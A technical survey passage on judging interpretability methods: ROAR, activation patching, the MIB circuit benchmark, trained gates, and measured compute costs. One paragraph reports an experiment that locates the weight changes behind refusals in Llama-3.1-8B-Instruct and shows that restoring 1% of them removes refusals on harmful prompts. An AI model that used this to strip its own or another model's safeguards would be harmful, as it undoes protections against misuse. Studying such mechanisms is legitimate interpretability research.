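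Another remedy is to fill the gap with plausible content from a generative model. Sarpong and Commey regard this as the principled solution, but it adds a second model whose output someone must also check. It also changes what the test measures. If the generator paints a new dog's head where the old one was, the class score may stay high even though the classifier relied on the head. Testing with several kinds of replacement takes less effort, and a ranking that holds for zeros, blur and generated content is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.

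### Retraining after removal

ROAR ("remove and retrain") avoids testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on. It replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with an uninformative value, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its test accuracy. If the map is good, removing these pixels should reduce accuracy more than removing random ones. KAR ("keep and retrain") instead keeps only the highest-scoring pixels, and accuracy should stay high if the map is good.

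The retrained network was trained on images with grey holes, so the holes alone should not disrupt its predictions. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness. The objection is that the retrained network is not the one the map explains. Suppose two pixels always have the same value, and the original network uses only the first. A faithful map gives all the credit to that pixel. When it is removed, the retrained network learns to use the second, accuracy stays the same, and the faithful map fails the test. A map that splits the credit between the two pixels would do better, even though it gives half the credit to a pixel the original network does not use.

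The shape of the removed area can also reveal the label. If the removed pixels trace the outline of a dog, a new network can learn to recognise that outline, so accuracy stays high even though the map marked the right pixels.

ROAR can still be defended as a useful test of whether a map finds pixels that carry information about the class. RectGrad and the trained gates of Yang and colleagues both beat random removal, which is evidence that their maps find such pixels. Showing that the original network used those pixels requires running the original network.

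### Human masks and planted evidence

Localisation tests do not alter the input. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. Other tests measure how much the top-scoring region overlaps with a mask, or how many of the top-scoring words a human annotator also marked.

These tests measure plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with what people would point to. Improving plausibility can reduce faithfulness, as happened when tuning the Routing Game for localisation made its pixel-flipping score worse.

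Localisation tests are more informative when researchers know the correct answer. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text classifiers in which researchers plant a shortcut, such as a word that always accompanies one label, and verify that the trained model relies on it. They then check whether an attribution method ranks that word near the top. The correct answer therefore comes from the model's verified behaviour rather than a person's idea of good evidence. However, a planted word is much simpler than most of what a model learns, so a method may find it easily and still miss evidence spread over a whole sentence.

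### What activation patching measures

Activation patching is similar to deleting part of the input, but it acts on a component inside the model and replaces the component's value with its value on a second input instead of zero. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note the argument that this replacement only gives the component values it would produce on a real input. The model may still never have produced this combination of values, since the other components keep their values from the first input.

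The result depends on the second input. In the three-unit network at (2, 1), unit 2 outputs 1:

| Second input | Unit 2's output there | Network output after patching | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | +2 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| (3, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same unit appears harmful, helpful or irrelevant to the output depending on which alternative input the original is compared with, and all three results are correct. Mueller and colleagues accept that the alternative input largely defines the task. In indirect object identification, for example, swapping a name for a random one tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a narrower question than how it produces the right name. Their benchmark fixes the alternative input for every example so that all methods are tested on the same question.

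Patching one component at a time also misses effects that appear only when several change together. For many components, RelP and LTP agree well with patching, but this shows only that they approximate the effect of patching each component alone.

### Benchmarks for circuits

MIB tests whole circuits instead. A method scores every connection between a model's components. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring connections, gives everything else its value from the second input, and computes

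faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where m is the logit difference between the original answer and the second input's answer, and the empty circuit keeps no connections. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model.

The benchmark repeats this at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and summarises the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, where higher is better, and is suited to finding components that support a behaviour. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better. It is suited to explaining everything the model does, including what works against the behaviour.

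These goals lead to very different scores in the three-unit network. With (0, 0) as the second input, keeping only unit 1 gives an output of 3, so this circuit's faithfulness is 3. The circuit scores three times as high as the full network under CPR because it leaves out unit 2, which lowers the output, but it has an error of 2 under CMD.

These are some of the 2025 results. The first column comes from a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. It gives the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one, so higher is better. The other columns give CMD.

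| Method | Known circuit | Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
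| Trained mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Mueller and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients over inputs did best on average across all tasks and models. Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 Small but, surprisingly, did much worse than its own approximations on Qwen, and worse than random on the known circuit. They suggest this is because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection separately. Whichever reason matters more, agreement with single-connection patching cannot be the final standard for judging a circuit.

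The rankings also depend on the choice of intervention. Attribution patching can estimate the effect of replacing an activation with either its value from the second input or its average. On GPT-2 Small, the average version had a CMD of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for the second-input version, which matched the benchmark's own replacement. On the known circuit, the average version was slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.73. The second-input version's large lead on GPT-2 Small may therefore reflect its match with the test more than a better account of the model, although the two comparisons use different networks.

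*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient in MIB's two best attribution methods with the signal from RelP, which uses a modified backward pass. It concludes that RelP works well for connections between large modules as well as for fine-grained features.

### The current leader and its score

In September 2026, a method with trained gates led the benchmark's public leaderboard. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn one score s for each component or connection from many examples of a task. Each training step draws a random budget k and gives every component the gate

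α = sigmoid(s + c),

where the constant c makes the gates add up to k. The component then outputs α times its own value plus 1 − α times its value from the second input. Training adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. Because k varies from step to step, one set of scores has to work for circuits of every size. These are forward gates, but they are closely related to averaged gradients. Arora and colleagues prove that the expected result of the first step of plain gradient descent is a weighted form of Integrated Gradients, shifted so that the scores average zero.

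On the leaderboard's private test set, the method averaged 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead ranged from 46% to 343% across combinations of model and task. On the public test set, it beat every baseline that Arora and colleagues had tuned themselves, by statistically significant margins.

A circuit that matched the full model would have a CPR of 1, but these circuits average 5.6. Their average CMD must be at least 4.6, because the average distance from 1 can't be smaller than the distance of the average from 1. Random circuits had a CMD of about 0.7 in 2025. The ranking therefore shows that the method is very good at finding components that push toward the answer, but not that the circuits behave like the model.

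Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because the logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor ones at others. The area also uses a linear scale for circuit size, so circuits with more than half of the connections take up half of the scale, and large circuits dominate the score. A random ranking scores about 0.25 simply because its faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 over that half.

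The paper proposes a measure called compactness, which counts how often the circuit prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. The paper's method sometimes scored higher than Integrated Gradients and sometimes slightly lower, depending on the type of component. Sampling small budgets more often in training put it ahead but lowered its CPR somewhat. Older trained masks with a fixed number of open gates had high CPR but scored lower on compactness than plain gradient times activation difference. The advantage of trained gates is therefore largest on the quantity they were trained to increase.

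AttnLRP, exact patching and the trained masks ranked components much as the new method did. Weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly but feed-forward blocks differently. This fits the RelP results on GPT-2, where the ordinary gradient was often accurate for attention outputs and poor for feed-forward outputs.

The comparisons described here do not give an equivalent ranking for image attribution, because each paper chooses its own models, baselines and metrics. Satkiewicz and colleagues report that pullback methods had the best average in 13 of 15 combinations of network and metric, but their comparison did not include LRP. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which the method that ranked highest on one faithfulness metric often ranked lowest on another. The best method overall for images would therefore depend mostly on the choice of metric.

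### When training and testing use the same intervention

Yang and colleagues test their maps with nearly the same masking they used to train the gates. Masking the top pixels does lower the class score, but this is weak evidence that the gates describe how the network reached its answer, because a map made of adversarial evidence would also do well on both the training loss and the test.

Training an explanation method on the test used to evaluate it can be justified. A method that searches directly for the components a model needs for a task should beat one that follows a fixed formula. Arora and colleagues defend their approach this way and cite earlier theoretical work that calls for methods that optimise the task directly. The argument holds when the explanation is meant to predict the effect of the intervention used in the test, but not when a good masking score is supposed to show that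 a map is faithful in some wider sense, or when the competing methods had no chance to optimise the same score.

A fair test starts with held-out inputs, which are easy to provide when gates are fitted on a dataset. MIB, for example, has a private test set whose indirect object identification examples include names and objects absent from the public data. When gates are fitted to a single image, the tester has no second image to hold out and must hold out interventions instead.

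Testing gates with an intervention not used in training helps show whether they identify what the model uses. Gates trained by dimming pixels toward zero, for example, could be tested with blur, patches from other photographs or generated content. The Matryoshka leaderboard score comes from new inputs, but it uses the same kind of replacement and the same logit difference as the training. Transfer between tasks is better evidence than that score. On Llama-3.1-8B, scores learned on subtraction and on a separate addition task both ranked the same two attention heads highly, and earlier work had already linked those heads to arithmetic.

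Arora and colleagues also measured outcomes outside the training objective, in an experiment on model weights. They trained gates on the weight differences between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its base version, using a judge's scores to find the changes responsible for refusals. Restoring 1% of the weights to their base values also removed refusals on a second set of harmful prompts, while accuracy on maths problems fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. An averaged-gradient method with the same loss and the same 1% removed most refusals too, but it lowered the instruction-following score more, to 47.5 compared with 71.7 for the trained gates. The main comparison doesn't include restoring a random 1% of the weights, so it doesn't show how much of this any small change would achieve.

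Such controls matter even more for backward gates. One control passes random gate values through the same layers and multiplies the result by the same image, to measure how much of a map's score comes from the architecture and the input. A second control drops the backward pass and trains a free mask over the pixels with the same loss and number of steps. If the free mask does equally well, the test has detected no benefit from the gates. Yang and colleagues report neither control for their gates, though they compare their maps with other trained masks.

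The methods also need equal tuning. Each should get the same number of trial settings on the same validation inputs, and for a fixed rule such as LRP, those settings should include γ or the treatment of attention. *Playing the Network Backward* did this for its image tests by running a grid search for every method that had settings. Without equal tuning, a trained method can score higher because its settings were searched more thoroughly, regardless of what its gates have learned.

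## Computing cost and ease of interpretation

Counting passes through the network gives a first estimate of what an explanation costs. A backward pass for attribution computes no gradients for the weights, so it needs about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. The table counts passes for one explanation:

| Kind of gate or method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Stored values | Trained values | Differentiates a backward pass? |
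|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gates, soft gates, LRP, LTP | 1 | 1 | Activations | None | No |
| DeepLIFT, attribution patching, RelP | 2 | 1 | Activations for two inputs | None | No |
| SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, n points | n | n | Activations for one point at a time | None | No |
| PatternAttribution, after fitting | 1 | 1 | Activations and patterns | One per weight | No |
| Gate predictor, after training | 1, plus the predictor | 0 | Hidden states | The predictor's weights | No |
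| Information bottleneck | 100, above one layer | 100, above one layer | Activations and gates | One per activation in that layer | No |
| Backward gates trained per image, r rounds | 3r | 4r | Activations and a recorded backward pass | About 13.5 million for VGG-16 | Yes |
| Activation patching, M components | M + 2 | 0 | Replacement activations | None | No |

The trained backward gates take a lot of computation because each round needs four backward passes. One produces the map, two carry the loss back through the two masked images, and the last runs through the recorded first pass to reach the gates. Forward gates, such as those of the information bottleneck, avoid the last pass because they affect the classifier's output directly.

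Storing 13.5 million gates at 32-bit precision takes 54 MB. Adam, the optimiser that Yang and colleagues used, also keeps two running averages for each gate. Together with the gradient, these bring the total to about 217 MB per image.

### Measured times for images

Yang and colleagues report a running time of about 3 seconds for an ImageNet-sized image with VGG-16 on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti. The time grows with the number of training rounds, so stopping early would reduce it.

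Satkiewicz and colleagues timed eleven methods on batches of ten images, using an Nvidia RTX 4050 with 6 GB of memory. All times are in seconds per batch:

| Method | ResNet50 | PVT | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.074 |
| Soft pullback | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.130 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.270 | 0.289 | 0.334 |
| Pullback ascent | 0.419 | 0.349 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.632 | 2.802 | 3.349 |
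| SmoothGrad with pullbacks | 4.101 | 3.222 | 5.736 |
| FusionGrad | 5.713 | 6.961 | 12.185 |
| FusionGrad with pullbacks | 8.819 | 7.383 | 12.587 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.448 | 13.308 | 13.754 |
| GradientShap | 0.423 | 2.926 | 1.083 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.222 | 0.161 | 0.575 |

GradientShap averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the input. The soft pullback and the gradient each need one backward pass, but the soft pullback takes 1.4 to 1.8 times as long because its special rules add work at the gated layers.

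Extra passes do not always improve the explanation. On ResNet50, averaging soft pullbacks over noisy inputs takes 42 times as long as computing a single one and raises Infidelity from 6.0 to 8.1 (lower is better). Additional ascent steps help on PVT, where Infidelity falls from 6.2 after one step to 1.9 after three, 1.6 after five and 1.56 after ten. On ResNet50, five steps lower it only from 6.0 to 5.4.

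*Playing the Network Backward* reports the time per image for ViT-B/16 on one GPU. The Routing Game takes 0.10 seconds, or 0.17 with the extra pass that estimates variances. Averaging over 50 transformed copies of the image raises these times to 4.93 and 8.66 seconds. At τ = 1, the averaging changes localisation only from 0.509 to 0.520 and worsens the pixel-flipping score from 6.97 to 7.72. The averaging is meant to remove the grid pattern that the image patches leave in the map, so it may still be worthwhile for maps that people will inspect.

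In the same comparison, the gradient takes 0.02 seconds, LRP-γ 0.08, AttnLRP 0.10, SmoothGrad 1.12 and KernelSHAP 6.71. KernelSHAP needs no backward pass, but it runs the model 2,208 times with parts of the image masked, then fits scores for 80 image regions to the results. LRP-γ takes four times as long as the gradient with the same number of passes, so pass counts are only a rough guide to running time.

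Times per explanation also exclude the time spent choosing settings. The grid search in *Playing the Network Backward* covered 2,021 configurations across all methods, on 50 validation images. That makes about 101,000 maps, which would take 2.8 hours to compute at 0.10 seconds each, not counting scoring.

These measurements can't be used to rank methods across papers, because the models and test setups differ. A soft pullback takes about 0.01 seconds per ResNet50 image, measured on a batch of ten, and the Routing Game takes 0.10 seconds per ViT-B/16 image. Ratios between running times within one paper are safer for comparison, though they still depend on how well each implementation is optimised.

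### Measured times for language models

Jantsch and colleagues timed LTP and activation patching on Nvidia A100 GPUs with 40 GB of memory, using the same batch size for both. Each cell gives patching first and LTP second:

| Model | Time, short factual prompts | Time, reading comprehension | Peak memory, reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.9 → 5.0 s | 5,371 → 129 s | 15.6 → 17.5 GB |
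| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 17.6 → 5.3 s | 7,229 → 142 s | 13.5 → 15.0 GB |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 10.3 → 4.0 s | 7,337 → 119 s | 7.9 → 9.6 GB |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.3 → 5.6 s | 9,604 → 171 s | 14.0 → 16.2 GB |

LTP is about 3 times as fast as patching on the short prompts and 42 to 61 times as fast on the long ones. The modest difference on short prompts suggests that these runs scored input tokens, since patching all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B one by one would need over a thousand passes per prompt. Longer prompts have more tokens to patch, and each pass takes longer.

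On the long prompts, LTP needs 11% to 22% more memory because it stores activations for the backward pass. The model's weights probably account for most of both totals, so working memory probably grows by a larger percentage. Jantsch and colleagues list this storage as a limitation for very large models and very long prompts.

### When training a gate predictor pays off

Suppose that fitting gates to one input takes 3 seconds, while a trained gate predictor takes 0.1 seconds and so saves 2.9. If training the predictor takes 10 hours, or 36,000 seconds, it pays off after

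36,000 / 2.9 ≈ 12,400 inputs.

For 1,000 inputs, fitting each one separately takes 50 minutes, while the predictor takes just over 10 hours, including training. For 100,000 inputs, the totals are 83 hours and 13 hours. Only the fitting time of 3 seconds per input was measured. The predictor's training time and its time per input are assumptions for illustration. A faster GPU that shortens all three times by the same factor doesn't change the break-even point, the number of inputs at which both methods take equally long. If the classifier is retrained, the predictor may need retraining too, because it learned from the old classifier's hidden states, and the count of inputs toward break-even would then restart.

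If a fixed rule is good enough and also takes 0.1 seconds, the predictor always takes more time in total because it has to be trained first. It is then worth using only if it gives better explanations.

### What the scores mean

For the three-unit network at x = (2, 1), where the output is 1, four kinds of method support different conclusions:

| Method | Result for (x₁, x₂) | What a reader can conclude |
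|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−1, 3) | A small increase in x₁ lowers the output at a rate of 1 |
| Basic LRP | (−2, 3) | Under this rule, the output of 1 divides into −2 and 3 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 1/√2 | (−0.84, 2.84) | Over nearby inputs, increasing x₁ lowers the output at an average rate of 0.84 |
| Trained backward gates | x₂ ranks above x₁ | Dimming x₂ lowers the output more than dimming x₁ |

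The gradient is the easiest to check, since anyone can change x₁ slightly and run the network again. The LRP scores are harder to check because they depend on a rule for dividing credit, and no single experiment on the network can confirm that x₁ contributed −2. They also can't be read as ordinary percentages, since x₂ would account for 300% of the output. A local average has a clear meaning only if the reader knows the type and amount of noise. The trained gates come from solving a masking problem, and their scores have no unit after rescaling.

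Satkiewicz and colleagues interpret a pullback as the weight vector of the linear function that the network applies at the current input. If that function stayed fixed, moving the input by α times the pullback ν would raise the score by α‖ν‖². In the three-unit network, the pullback with hard gates is (−1, 3), so ‖ν‖² is 10. A step of α = 0.1 raises the output from 1 to 2, as predicted. A step of α = 0.5 raises it to 5 instead of the predicted 6, because unit 2 closes and unit 3 opens during the step.

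The weight vector computed with soft gates belongs to a softened version of the real network, so its meaning is less direct than the gradient's, even when it scores better on faithfulness tests.

### Scores that do not add up to the output

When scores add up to the output, a reader can compare each one with the total and notice if part of the output is missing. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a score of 2 is large or small. Suppose a word's logit is 20, but the token scores add up to only 5.4, a gap of the size Jantsch and colleagues measured for LTP. A token with a score of 2.7 then accounts for half of the credit assigned to tokens but only 13.5% of the logit. Scaling the scores to total 20 would hide the gap, and would be correct only if the missing 14.6 were divided among the tokens in the same proportions as the original scores.

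A steady loss does less harm to rankings than a varying one. LTP's normalised gap of 0.73 had a standard deviation of 0.042 over 200 prompts, so it lost a similar fraction each time. This makes totals from different prompts easier to compare, but individual tokens may still lose different fractions. Satkiewicz and colleagues do not explicitly model the contribution of biases, so a pullback times the input may not add up to the class score, even without softening.

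An attribution also depends on which output it explains. LTP explains a word's logit, but the word's probability also depends on the logits of the other possible words. If there are two possible words with logits of 5 and 4, the first has a probability of 73%. A component that lowers the second word's logit to 2 raises this to 95%, yet LTP attributes nothing to that component if the first word's logit stays at 5. Jantsch and colleagues avoid explaining the probability because its gradient almost vanishes when one word has nearly all the probability. To see why the model gave one word a higher probability than another, a reader could instead explain the difference between their logits.

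### Detached gates and the reason for routing

Detaching attention weights gives a conditional explanation, which describes what information moved through the network given where the model attended. In the prompt about Anna and Ben, the second "Anna" helps the model predict that the book goes to Ben. If that word acts only by directing a head's attention to "Ben", a map with detached weights assigns attribution to "Ben" and none to the second "Anna" through this head. Someone auditing the prediction would then see where the answer came from but not why the model selected it.

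Including the routing can make a map less clear. When *Playing the Network Backward* used the full gradient through the attention block instead of detached weights, localisation fell from 0.711 to 0.624. The routing may still have been important to the prediction despite the lower localisation.

LTP's adjustable weights allow a practical compromise, which is to run the backward pass twice on the same stored activations, once with all the weight on content and once with all of it on queries, keys and feed-forward gates. Each pass produces a map, and a token that scores highly only in the second map probably matters for routing. The two maps together are not a complete explanation, because both omit signals that pass through content in one layer and a gate in another.

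### Gates that need explaining themselves

A reader can recompute an LRP score from the weights, the activations and a short formula. Recomputing a map from trained gates also requires the gate values, or their starting values and every detail of the optimisation. Storing the gates for 12,400 VGG-16 explanations would take about 670 GB at 32-bit precision, compared with about 7.5 GB for the maps alone.

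Storing the gates makes a map reproducible but not easy to understand. There are 13.5 million gate values, too many to inspect, and averaging each channel still leaves 4,224. The averages may not measure importance, since different gate settings can produce the same map. It is therefore safer to use the gates only to find a mask, and to present only the mask and the classifier's output on the masked image.

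### Choosing a method for a task

LTP and RelP are the practical choices for screening many components. Llama-3.1-8B has about 14,000 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so patching them individually would take about 450,000 forward passes per prompt. A backward pass takes little compute and can instead produce a shortlist for activation patching. The shortlist should be longer than the number of components sought, because LTP's top 20 attention heads included only 14 of patching's top 20 on indirect object identification. Patching the top 100 heads would still take about a tenth of the passes needed for all 1,024. Unlike LTP, RelP requires a suitable second prompt.

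A few extra seconds or minutes hardly matter when an auditor is examining one decision. The auditor can start with a fixed rule whose scores anyone can recompute, then remove the highest-ranked inputs in several ways and rerun the model. The auditor can also use trained gates to find other regions to test, if they repeat the fit from different starting values and discard regions that appear only once. If the decision depends on which information the model attended to, the audit should include a method that sends signal through the attention weights.

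When a report must divide a score among input features, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT with a stated baseline is better than a soft pullback. For quick checks while developing an image classifier, the gradient and the soft pullback are both fast enough to run on every batch. The tuned Routing Game suits object localisation on ViT-B/16, but it is a poor choice for finding everything the classifier used because its pixel-flipping results are weaker.
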